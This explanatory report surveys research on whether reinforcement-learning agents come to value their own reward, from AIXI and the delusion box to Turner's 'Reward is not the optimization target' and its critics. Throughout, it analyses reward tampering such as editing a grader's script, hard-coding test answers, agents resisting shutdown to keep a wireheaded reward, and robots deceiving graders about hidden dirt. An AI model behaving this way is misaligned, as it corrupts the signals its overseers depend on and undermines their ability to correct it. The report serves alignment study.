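# Whether agents trained by reinforcement learning will value their own reward, and how likely wireheading is

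## What reward does in training, and what wireheading means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, some process scores the result, and a learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is called the reward, or reward signal, and whatever produces it (a person, a test suite, another trained model) is called the grader. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build backgammon players and robot controllers, and now use it to refine large language models that have already learned to predict text.

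An agent that wanted reward for its own sake might find a quicker way to get it than doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current with a button. The rats pressed it so compulsively that they neglected food and sleep. Writers on AI call the machine equivalent wireheading. An agent wireheads when it takes control of the reward signal, or of the measurement behind it, instead of doing what the designers wanted to measure. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that want to do this, and much of the disagreement is about what reward does during training.

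### How a reward changes a policy

Training adjusts the policy, the network or rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Training runs in episodes. An episode usually means one bounded run of activity, such as a game of chess or a single attempt at a programming problem. In *Scheming AIs*, an analysis of whether AI systems would feign good behaviour in training, Carlsmith (2023) prefers to define an episode by incentives, as the stretch of time such that training does not actively penalise a model for ignoring everything that happens afterwards.

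A single reward may follow thousands of small computations, and the algorithm has to settle which of them to strengthen or weaken. This step is credit assignment. Policy-gradient methods, a family widely used on language models, handle it with one rule:

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the learning rate is a small constant that limits the size of each step. The baseline is an estimate of the reward to expect, often an average of past rewards. Subtracting it from the actual reward shows how much better or worse the result was than expected. A closely related quantity is usually called the advantage, which Wolfe explains in *REINFORCE*, a guide to one of these algorithms for people who train language models. The last term is the direction in which to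 move the weights to make the behaviour just observed more likely, as the notes for Stanford CS229, a machine-learning course, explain.

For example, a robot with one weight, *w*, can bin a piece of litter or leave it. Its probability of binning the litter is 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), which is 50% when *w* is 0. The gradient is one minus this probability if the robot bins the litter, and minus this probability if it leaves it. When *w* is 0, these values are 0.5 and −0.5. If the robot bins the litter and the grader records a reward of 1, then with a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.4, *w* increases by 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.1. This raises the probability of binning litter next time from 50% to about 52.5%.

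If the robot had left the litter and scored 0, the weight would have changed by 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5), which is again 0.1. The rule makes an action that scores below the baseline less likely, and with only two options, that makes the other one more likely. A reward of 3 for binning the litter would have increased the weight by 0.5 and the probability of binning to about 62%. A reward equal to the baseline would have left both unchanged.

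Reward enters this calculation once, as part of a multiplier that sets how far the weights move and whether the change makes the action more or less likely. The policy itself doesn't need to receive the reward as an input. In the sample program in OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of an introductory course, the function that chooses actions takes only the observation as input. The program stores rewards in a separate list while the agent acts. After a batch of episodes, it uses the reward totals to weight the log-probabilities and compute an update.

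Ringer (2023) compares reinforcement learning to selective breeding. Someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. In the more usual analogy, dog training, the dog sits because it likes biscuits and expects one. The breeding analogy is inaccurate in one respect, since gradient methods adjust a single network in small steps rather than selecting among many. But it correctly shows that an agent can become very good at earning reward without ever having received any.

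A trained model might aim to get more reward even if it never sees the reward, though Ringer treats it as obvious that a model in that position will have some other goal. People pursue a good posthumous reputation, which they will never observe. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that language models like GPT-4 have already learned the concept "reward" from human text, so a model may have the concept before it receives any reward. Some training set-ups also give the model information about reward. Many algorithms train a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, and engineers often let it share weights with the policy. Some designs include the reward as an input. The update rule therefore shows that training on reward does not automatically make a model want it, but leaves open whether training could do so.

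Credit assignment in this form is also crude. The Stanford lecture notes *Policy Gradients* point out that one reward may be credited to many unrelated earlier actions. If the robot happened to hum while it binned the litter, the update would strengthen the humming too. Averaging over many episodes removes much of this noise, as does crediting each action only with the rewards that came after it. Neither method can separate two things that always occur together in training, which matters a great deal for the question of whether an agent learned to want clean floors or high scores.

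### What it would mean to value reward

Much of the current debate starts from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward changes how the agent will think and act later. The substitution helps to show that "wanting reward" can mean at least three different things.

An agent might value the signal itself, the number that the grader assigns, but this could mean valuing any of several parts of the reward process. Carlsmith distinguishes the sensors that collect data about the agent's behaviour, the evaluator that turns the data into a score, the computer that stores the score, and the algorithm that uses it to update the weights. These parts vary together in training, so training gives an agent little reason to value one over another. Outside training, the agent's behaviour would depend on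 which part it valued. An agent that valued the sensor data might fool a camera, while one that valued the stored number might edit a database. Carlsmith also describes an agent that wants to act in ways the 2023 grader would have approved, even in 2024 when a different grader is in use. Such an agent has much less reason to interfere with the current grader.

When people speak of rewards, they usually mean an experience, above all pleasure. Turner writes that he does not know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error in the brain (the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, roughly analogous to reward minus baseline), but he does not think they are the same. He also guesses that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. Someone who chooses the pleasure values an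 experience, and may have no interest in having their synapses adjusted. The update rule neither provides nor requires an experience, so the human case does not apply to a trained network without further argument.

An agent could also value having its own cognition updated, which is different from valuing its reward score. Suppose engineers stop training a model but leave the grader running, so that scores still appear on a screen but the weights no longer change. An agent that valued being updated would lose what it wanted, but one that valued the score would not.

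An agent might want any of these terminally, for its own sake, or instrumentally, as a means to something else. Carlsmith compares an employee who simply likes getting good performance reviews with one who wants them in order to get a raise and buy a nicer house. The same distinction applies to interfering with the reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, remarks that an AI might want control of its reward button only to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse, in which case it would be seeking power rather than reward. This report uses "reward-seeking" broadly, for any behaviour that depends on the agent's beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether as an end or as a means.

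Turner defines a reward optimizer more narrowly, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that the shop is close by or that the evening will be fun. The person is a reward optimizer only if they would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Having gotten a lot of reward from pizza in the past is not enough.

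The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward. In a later post reviewing the essay, Turner set out what would count as finding such an agent. A system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told to maximise reward, would have to choose the reward signal over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and would also have to try to influence the signal itself.

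A test of choices cannot identify the motive, because an agent that sought reward only to protect some other goal could pass. A model's written reasoning does not settle the motive either. Turner lists four things that a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X" could reflect: loose talk for doing well, an imitation of how AIs reason in the model's training text, a plan in which reward serves another goal, or a desire for reward for its own sake. The test also requires situations in which getting reward and doing the task call for different choices, and designers of training environments try hard to avoid creating those.

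### Tampering, gaming and doing the task

Suppose the task is to write a function that converts dates from one format to another, and the grader runs twenty tests and records the fraction passed as the reward. A model might write a function that converts dates correctly, which earns a reward of 1. It might write a function that returns the expected answers for the twenty test inputs but is useless for any other date, which also earns 1. Or it might edit the grader's script to record a 1 regardless of the test results.

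Hard-coding the answers is specification gaming, because the model earns reward through an unintended solution and leaves the reward mechanism alone. Rewriting the script is reward tampering, which means altering the mechanism that computes, stores or delivers reward. Everitt and colleagues make much the same distinction, and they also count it as tampering when a model corrupts the information that reaches the reward function, for example by giving the grader a forged log of test results. Wireheading means tampering with reward instead of doing the task. It excludes specification gaming, in which the grader is unchanged but what it measures doesn't fully match the task.

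The update rule treats all three programs the same way. Each results in a recorded reward of 1, so with the same baseline each gets the same positive multiplier. Any difference in their effect on training must come from how often the model tries each program and what it was computing when it did.

The boundary of tampering can be unclear, and Carlsmith concedes the same about the line between a reward process and the thing it rewards. If a model deletes a failing test from a project folder, it is tampering if the grader runs the files in that folder, but just submitting bad work if the grader keeps its own copy.

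According to Turner, "reward hacking" has covered both gaming and tampering since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016, but usage still varies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published experiments, puts studies of both under that heading. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead separates the terms by timing. It associates "reward hacking" with models learning to exploit flawed rewards during training, and studies "specification gaming" in deployment, such as when a model meets a sales quota by logging an invalid sale.

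When language models began hard-coding answers to tests, people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He nearly agreed, and drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed, but then decided that his essay had never been about specification gaming. The distinction between reward optimization and specification gaming is sound, but he defines the first by its motive, increasing the signal for its own sake, and the second by what the model does. Specification gaming alone is weak evidence about whether a model cares about reward, because an agent that cared only about reward would hard-code test answers whenever that was the easiest way to score, and so would an agent with no concept of reward whose past hard-coding had earned high scores.

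The phrase "RL agent" causes a similar problem. Everitt and colleagues use it for any agent that optimizes a reward signal. That is a reasonable starting point for their mathematics, but applying the definition to agents trained by reinforcement learning assumes that they optimize reward, which is the point in dispute.

There are three main positions on whether agents trained by reinforcement learning will value reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied in the comments on Turner's essay, expects training to favour policies that choose actions based on predicted reward, because in a system that understands the world well, such policies will tend to outscore those that just try to do the task. Turner holds that reward shapes an agent's values but does not usually become its main value, because credit assignment mostly strengthens thoughts about the task. Steve Byrnes holds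 that an agent may or may not try to maximise reward, depending on the learning algorithm and on what the agent explores while its values are forming.

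## Why capable agents were expected to pursue the reward signal

Well before engineers used reinforcement learning on large language models, theorists predicted that capable agents would pursue reward. They were studying mathematical agents that receive reward as an input, predict how much of it each action will bring, and choose the action with the highest prediction. The policy of the litter-binning robot described earlier never receives its reward as an input, because the reward is only used to change the policy's weights.

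### AIXI

The best-known of these agents is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In each cycle AIXI acts and then receives an input consisting of an observation and a reward. Its task is to maximise the sum of its future rewards. If it knew the probabilities that govern its environment, it could calculate the best action. An earlier paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, defines an agent that knows these probabilities, and no other policy has a higher expected reward than this agent's.

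AIXI doesn't have this knowledge, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. It discards the programs that disagree with its past inputs and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−*n*), where *n* is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so AIXI favours simple explanations. To evaluate an action, it works through each input that might follow, the best action it could then take, the inputs that might follow that, and so on to the end of its planning horizon. It takes the weighted average of the total reward over the remaining programs and picks the action with the highest average.

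No computer could run AIXI, because doing so would mean considering infinitely many programs. Theorists use it to study how much an agent could achieve if it learned and planned perfectly.

This calculation doesn't include the designers' purpose. If AIXI believed it could keep its reward at the maximum by interfering with the device that delivers it, that plan would score higher than doing the intended task. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, includes an example of wireheading and describes it as "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wishes to maximise reward. Turner writes that AIXI would always kill its operators and then wirehead forever, unless they gave it something like a constant reward, but he disputes that we can learn anything about trained networks from this.

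### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a simple way to study agents that can interfere with their own inputs. It divides the world into an inner environment, which contains the real task, and a "delusion box" that all the agent's observations of that environment pass through. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes a program for the box to run, so the agent can make it output anything. The box stands for whatever shortcut a capable agent might find in practice, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

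Ring and Orseau then compared four agents. All of them plan in the same way as AIXI, but they value different things.

The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward in its input. It programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects from ordinary work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since it yields 1 if the box is there. Ordinary work is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if we generously suppose that it earns a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

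*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

If ordinary work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be about 67% confident that the box exists before it cheats. At an average of 0.9, it needs to be about 91% confident. The more ordinary work earns, the more evidence the agent needs, but it will always cheat given enough evidence.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it achieves its goal and 0 otherwise, and the value of success halves with each step the agent takes to reach it. Ring and Orseau define the goal in terms of observations, so the agent can program the box to display the observations that count as success. Suppose faking success takes three steps and achieving it takes ten. The agent will then use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. This discounting makes it much quicker to use the box than the reward maximiser.

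The prediction-seeking agent gets utility from predicting its next input correctly. It also uses the box, which it programs to output an easily predictable sequence, because real observations would only cause mistakes.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, so it looks for inputs that it can't predict. It has little reason to use the box, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from a sequence that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal version of this agent would not use the box consistently, and they suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That recommendation addresses only self-deception, and an agent that tries to learn as much as possible might still do many things its designers would object to.

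The comparison shows that an agent can deceive itself even without a reward signal. The goal-seeking agent does so because its goal refers to its observations and not to the world behind them. This also damages it more than overwriting the reward damages the reinforcement-learning agent, which can leave the rest of its input intact and still see what is going on. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

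An agent that still perceives its surroundings accurately can defend its delusion box. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In one simple case, the rewritten agent becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The original agent gets full reward only as long as its code survives, so the policy that maximises reward is also the best one for staying intact. They conclude that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box would behave, "under reasonable circumstances", like an agent whose only purpose is survival. Theorists therefore did not regard wireheading as harmless, because even with its reward at the maximum, a wireheading agent would have a strong reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

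Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and some of them apply only to agents that already know their environment. They also assume that the learning agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists, which matters for agents that learn by trial and error.

### Rewards as evidence about a goal

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but they argue that a sufficiently intelligent one will realise it can modify its sensors to always report a reward of 1.

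They separate the reward that a judge gives from the reward that the agent observes. Normally these are the same, but an agent that tampers with its sensor can make them differ. A reinforcement-learning agent, as they define it, evaluates an action like this:

value = sum over states and readings of P(state | action) × P(reading | state) × reading

The "reading" is the reward that the sensor reports. The judge's opinion affects the value only through the sensor, so breaking the link between them costs the agent nothing. A utility agent, by contrast, evaluates the state of the world directly:

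value = sum over states of P(state | action) × utility of the state

The utility agent gains nothing by altering the sensor, because the reading doesn't appear in the formula. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people offered Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users pleasant delusions but makes them useless in the real world. Only the reinforcement-learning agent would enter. But someone has to write the utility function, which is easy for chess and very hard for a goal like making people happy.

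Value reinforcement learning is an attempt to combine the advantages of both approaches. The agent starts out unsure what its designers want and treats each reward as evidence about it. This alone doesn't prevent wireheading, because an agent that can tamper with its evidence can make itself believe that the designers want something easy to achieve.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose the game. The agent considers two utility functions, both of which give the neutral position 0. It assigns probability 2/3 to the first, which gives losing −1, and 1/3 to the second, which gives losing +1. The agent considers losing on purpose while setting its sensor to report a reward of 1. It foresees that receiving this reward after a loss would convince it that the second function is correct. Judged by what it would then believe, the plan is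 worth 1, more than the 0 it would get from the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent predicts both the reward its sensor will show and the reward the judge would give, based on its current uncertainty about the goal. It may only take actions for which these predictions agree. If it rigs its sensor, it predicts a reading of 1 with near certainty but gives only a 1/3 chance that the judge would award 1 for a loss, so it may not carry out the plan. They prove that, under this restriction, the agent evaluates actions by its present beliefs about the goal. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

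They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, combining five situations in the world with four settings of the reward sensor. One setting reported the true reward, one reversed it, one always reported −3 and one always reported 3. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The restricted agent worked out a suitable set of beliefs about the goal from two states known to be free of tampering, and under most settings all its permitted actions left the sensor alone.

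The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. It also requires the agent's two predictions to agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor. The designers would have to arrange this, and nobody knows how to do so for a large neural network, whose predictions are not available in such a neat form. Still, the proof shows that even an ideal planner can learn from reward without maximising the reading on its sensor. Whether it maximises that reading depends on what its designers or its training have set it up to evaluate.

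### The message and what it refers to

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne developed the problem of ambiguous evidence into a general argument about advanced agents. When people reward an agent because something in the world satisfies them, the agent has to work out what the reward depends on. Cohen and his coauthors argue that the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and that no observation could refute this conclusion.

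A person might train a robot to clean a floor by watching it and typing scores into a computer, which sends them to the robot as reward. The robot could suppose that its goal is a clean floor or a high number in the computer, and every score it has received fits both ideas. It can test them by typing in its own score while the floor is dirty. If that score arrives as reward, the robot has learned that reward depends on the number in the computer, and it can now get as much reward as it likes.

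The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person could.
- It plans under uncertainty and understands when an experiment is worth the cost.
- It doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the goal that its designers intended.
- Testing one idea against the other is cheap.
- Its possible actions are varied enough to include some way of taking control of the reward.
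- It can defeat people who try to stop it.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a Towards AI summary of the paper, notes that a simple system with a restricted set of actions could not intervene in its reward, but that internet access could allow many complex actions. It suggests that people would find it no easier to beat such an agent than to beat AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at Go.

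If the assumptions hold, the consequences go well beyond a corrupted score. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave none for growing food. This is Ring and Orseau's survival agent on a larger scale. The agent could always use more energy to make its reward slightly more secure.

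The argument depends heavily on the assumption about bias. An agent can strongly favour one of two ideas that fit the evidence equally well, and people settle most ambiguities this way. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent would refuse to type in its own score, because it would expect a high reading but wouldn't expect the judge to approve of a dirty floor. But it avoids the experiment only because its designers gave it suitable beliefs about the goal beforehand, which is the kind of bias that Cohen and colleagues assume an advanced agent will lack. Cohen and colleagues also discuss other ways to avoid the problem, such as making the agent care only about the near future or training it to imitate people, and explain their concerns about each.

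### Which explanation fits the rewards best

This reasoning also applies to training itself. Suppose training favours whichever internal model best predicts the rewards. A model of the process that actually delivers reward will predict them at least as well as an equally detailed model of the intended task. If the grader never makes mistakes, the two do equally well; otherwise, the model of the delivery process does better.

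For example, suppose the person scoring the cleaning robot can't see under the sofa. Under one model, reward depends on whether the floors are clean, with random scoring errors 1% of the time. Under a second model, reward depends on what the person can see. The robot then leaves dirt under the sofa and gets full marks. That result had a probability of 1% under the first model and nearly 100% under the second, so this one observation shifts the odds toward the second by a factor of about 100.

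More careful feedback doesn't remove the difficulty. Engineers could penalise the robot whenever they catch it interfering with the computer that stores its score. A model of the delivery process would predict those penalties, but it would also predict no penalty for interference the engineers miss, or for manipulating the person who types the scores. Feedback can correct a particular kind of tampering, but all of it arrives through the process that a tampering agent would want to control, so on this argument training can never rule out the idea that the process itself is the goal.

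Turner replies that reinforcement learning of policies doesn't select among hypotheses about reward. He argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward instead reinforces the computations that led to it. The policy-gradient rule supports him here, since it has no term for how well the network predicted the reward. A robot that understands its grader gets no larger multiplier on its update for binning the litter than one that doesn't.

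The fitting argument establishes only that training might produce accurate beliefs about reward, not a desire for reward. Those beliefs are enough to make AIXI seek reward, because it is designed to act on whatever it believes will bring reward. A trained policy, however, could know exactly how its grader works and use that knowledge for something else, or not use it at all. We need a further reason to expect training to connect these beliefs to reward-seeking action. One candidate is the selection argument that policies which use these beliefs score higher.

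The reply is weaker for methods that train a network to predict reward and then use its predictions to choose actions. A value function is such a predictor, and it is trained to be accurate. In many policy-gradient systems, the value function only helps compute the baseline, so it does not directly affect what the agent does. In other systems, the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. A value function that correctly estimated the reward from tampering would then lead the agent to tamper.

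Turner also thinks the order in which a network learns things could matter. For example, if it first learns to care about making diamonds and only later learns about its training process, there may be little pressure left to make it care about that process. But some results suggest that large networks contain the beginnings of many possible solutions from the start, and that the same data pushes a network in much the same direction regardless of when the network sees it. Nobody has settled which account better describes reinforcement learning in large networks.

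### Convergence theorems and exploration

Textbook convergence theorems are another reason to expect agents to pursue reward. Under specific conditions, they guarantee that some learning algorithms will reach an optimal policy, meaning one that earns as much reward as possible. If tampering with the reward signal earns more reward than anything else, an agent following an optimal policy will tamper with it.

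Turner explains the idea with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state the agent could be in. It repeatedly updates each entry with this rule:

value of a state = highest available (reward for a move + γ × value of the next state)

The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Turner's example, a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. Suppose the drug is five moves away and gives a single reward of 100, while the moves toward it earn nothing. Suppose also that staying at home earns 1 per move. If γ is 0.9, staying at home forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

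On the first pass through the table, the state one move from the drug gets a value of 100. On the second pass, the state before it gets 90, then the next gets 81, and so on. After five passes, setting off for the drug from home is worth about 66, which is much more than 10, so under the optimal policy the agent leaves home and travels across the world to take the drug. If we replace the drug with a button that controls reward, the agent goes to the button for the same reason.

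Turner objects that this obviously doesn't happen to real learners, and that they don't meet the theorems' conditions. Your own learning algorithm, for example, doesn't force you to try cocaine. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so he expects general agents in the real world not to explore that way, and therefore not to discover wireheading by accident. He concludes that the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little—even in spirit".

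He is right that the guarantees fail. Standard proofs for algorithms that learn from experience require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, and a large neural network that generalises from one state to another violates other conditions of the proofs. Theorists who work on ideal agents have also recognised that exploring enough to guarantee optimal behaviour can be fatal, as the title of *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) suggests.

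But an outcome can be likely even when no theorem guarantees it. Engineers often train agents without meeting the conditions of any theorem, and the agents still learn to get high reward. Turner's reason for expecting little exploration also applies better to a robot in the world than to software in training. A language model that breaks something in a simulated coding environment can keep training, because the engineers reset the environment before the next episode. They can run thousands of episodes, and the model may need only one command to access the file that holds the test results.

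Value iteration calculates the best policy from a complete description of the environment, without exploring, so the policy leads the agent to the distant drug even if the agent has never been near it. An agent that has learned an accurate enough model of the world could similarly work out that tampering would increase its reward. Whether it would then want to tamper depends on what it uses to evaluate its plans.

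In the comments on Turner's essay, Christiano argued that incomplete exploration could plausibly lead an agent to learn "task completion" instead of "reward" only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. If graders regularly make small mistakes, an agent can encounter cases where task completion and reward differ without ever finding a reward button.

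Byrnes replied that the early stages of training could matter more than the eventual optimum. If reward closely matches task completion in the first examples, the agent might come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both. An agent that mostly wanted to complete the task, and was smart enough to understand its situation, could then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He pointed out that nobody expects an agent to explore by dropping an anvil on its own head. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, added that even without deliberate avoidance, incomplete exploration could leave an agent with goals other than reward before training has converged.

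Turner also advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can understand what pressing it would do. He compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib. This could work where the reward mechanism is a single object that engineers can put out of reach. It is harder when the agent works on the same computer as its grader, or when a person it talks to decides the score. In those cases, the exploration reply gives a reason to doubt that wireheading is inevitable, but little assurance that training will avoid it.

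### Which agents the proofs cover

The formal results apply to agents that receive reward as an input, predict how their actions will affect it, and choose the actions they predict will bring the most reward. Such an agent will wirehead once it believes it can take control of the signal and get more reward that way than by doing the task. Versions of the result also cover agents with other goals, if those goals refer to the agents' own observations. A utility agent whose goal refers to the state of the world is not covered, even if it is just as intelligent.

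Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, consider ideal Bayesian agents a useful guide to practical ones. Roughly, a Bayesian agent updates its beliefs correctly on the evidence. They expect agents to approach this ideal as they become more intelligent, because any intelligent agent has an incentive to move closer to it. They also warn against reading too much into Bayesian results when considering practical agents, since a neural network updates its beliefs imperfectly.

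Imperfect updating is probably the smaller of the two gaps between these agents and trained networks. Better reasoning gives an agent more accurate beliefs and better plans but not a new goal, so a utility agent that became a perfect Bayesian would still be a utility agent. To apply the results to trained networks, we would have to show that training tends to make them evaluate plans by predicted reward. Turner doubts this, and writes that as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI in the limit.

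The type of training algorithm doesn't determine whether the proofs apply either. Everitt and Hutter distinguish model-based agents, which plan with an explicit model of their environment, from model-free agents, which only learn how much reward to expect from each action. AIXI is model-based, and Turner limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. But Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that a model-free agent may build a model of its environment implicitly. In an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one critic of Turner argues that model-free training can produce a network that does model-based reinforcement learning internally, and that a model-based algorithm can produce something that does not optimise reward. If so, the proofs would apply to some networks trained by model-free methods, but only those that had learned both to plan and to judge their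 plans by the reward they expect.

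## Why reward may shape an agent without becoming its goal

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope doubt that training normally teaches a network to judge its plans by the reward it expects. Turner sets out their argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and when an agent is working on a task, most of those computations are about the task. The agent therefore comes to want things in the world, such as litter in the bin, rather than reward.

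### What a reward strengthens

We can see how this works by giving the litter-binning robot two inputs. This is only an illustration, and far simpler than a real network. The first input is 1 when the robot sees litter. The second is 1 when the robot is predicting that binning the litter will earn reward. Each input has its own weight, which starts at 0, and the weights of the active inputs add up to set the probability of binning. When the robot bins the litter, each weight changes by

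learning rate × (reward − baseline) × (1 − probability of binning) × input

With the same numbers as before, if the robot bins the litter without predicting reward, training increases its first weight by 0.1. Its second weight stays at 0 because the second input was 0. If the robot had been predicting reward, training would have increased both weights by 0.1, and predictions of reward would have more influence on its future behaviour.

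The same could happen in Turner's pizza example. If you were thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would reinforce that thought and make you a little more like someone who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading, but adds that you must also have thought about where to buy food, so some of the credit would still go to thoughts about the world.

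The robot in the illustration has fixed inputs, but a real network also learns what to compute. One commenter asked why, on Turner's reasoning, GPT-3 ever began to think about the meanings of words rather than only the statistical associations between them. Turner pointed to a footnote where he had acknowledged that credit assignment does more than rearrange existing thoughts. He had originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that preceded it. This isn't true in general, so in November 2022 he revised the essay to describe reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He accepts that training could connect a prediction of reward to an action for the first time, but thinks this is only one of several ways an agent's values could develop.

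Turner's argument therefore depends on which changes are easiest for training to make. He thinks that learning tends to build on concepts the agent already uses. For example, if you already run away from wolves and then a bear frightens you, you might learn to run from large furry animals in general. For small updates, we can write down how rewarding one action, A, affects the probability of another action, B:

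change in log-probability of B ≈ learning rate × (reward − baseline) × overlap of A and B

The overlap is the dot product of the gradients of the two actions' log-probabilities. It is large when the same changes to the weights would make both actions more likely. Researchers call the function that gives these overlaps the neural tangent kernel. Putting a bottle in the bin probably overlaps a lot with putting a can in the bin, and very little with pressing a button that the robot has never touched.

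But that is a guess about a particular network, and the rule doesn't guarantee it. If a network used the same weights to work out what any grader will reward, rewarding it on one task would strengthen that reasoning on every other task. Turner also acknowledges that he is describing gradient updates in English, and our concepts may not fit them neatly.

### The robot and its button

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press sends a reward, which updates the robot's network. While the robot works, its network is probably processing the room around it, so the updates strengthen rules like "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it".

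Suppose the robot later learns how the button works and considers pressing it. It correctly predicts that pressing the button would trigger an update that makes it more likely to press again. Turner asks, "Why, exactly, would the AI seize the button?" The robot's past rewards strengthened its tendency to put trash away, and pressing the button doesn't put any trash away. The robot would find the update attractive only if it already valued updates or something that comes with them.

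Unlike AIXI, the robot could fully understand what the button does and still not press it, because it learned in training to rank plans by what happens to the trash.

However, a robot that valued clean rooms could have practical reasons to want its cognition updated. If it found a faster way to sort bottles, it might press the button immediately afterwards to make the method a habit. This would be risky, because the update would also reinforce reaching for the button, the last thing the robot did before the reward. It might also take control of the button to prevent updates it didn't want, as Pope suggested. In either case, it would want the button as a means to clean rooms. A robot that planned further ahead might avoid the button altogether, because pressing it could change what it valued.

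The example is easiest to accept if the person with the button never makes mistakes. If the person sometimes rewards the robot for pushing trash behind a sofa, the updates will also strengthen computations about what the person can see. The robot might then come to value rooms that look clean. This goal is still about the world rather than reward, but the person didn't intend it, and it gives the robot a reason to deceive them.

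### Why single out reward?

An obvious reply is that early in training the robot might think "if putting this away will lead to reward, grab it", and a successful attempt would reinforce that thought. In the 2022 essay, Turner answers by imagining that the robot works in a blue room. We could equally suppose that it thinks "if putting this away will lead to the wall being blue, grab it", and that training makes it obsessed with blue walls. Nobody expects this, so Turner asks why we should consider either possibility in the first place.

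The comparison is a good argument against expecting an agent to value reward just because reward accompanies success. Many other things accompany success too. To expect the agent to value reward in particular, we need a reason to believe it would think about reward and use those thoughts to choose its actions.

But unlike reward, the wall's color doesn't depend on whether the robot does its job, so wanting blue walls would give the robot no reason to pick anything up. The weight of the trash can is a fairer comparison, because it changes when the robot succeeds. A robot that wanted a heavy trash can would do well in training until it discovered that it could fill the can with bricks. If the grader then gave no reward for bricks, training would begin to discourage the desire for a heavy can. Training would not discourage a desire for reward in the same way, because any successful way of getting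 reward is, by definition, rewarded.

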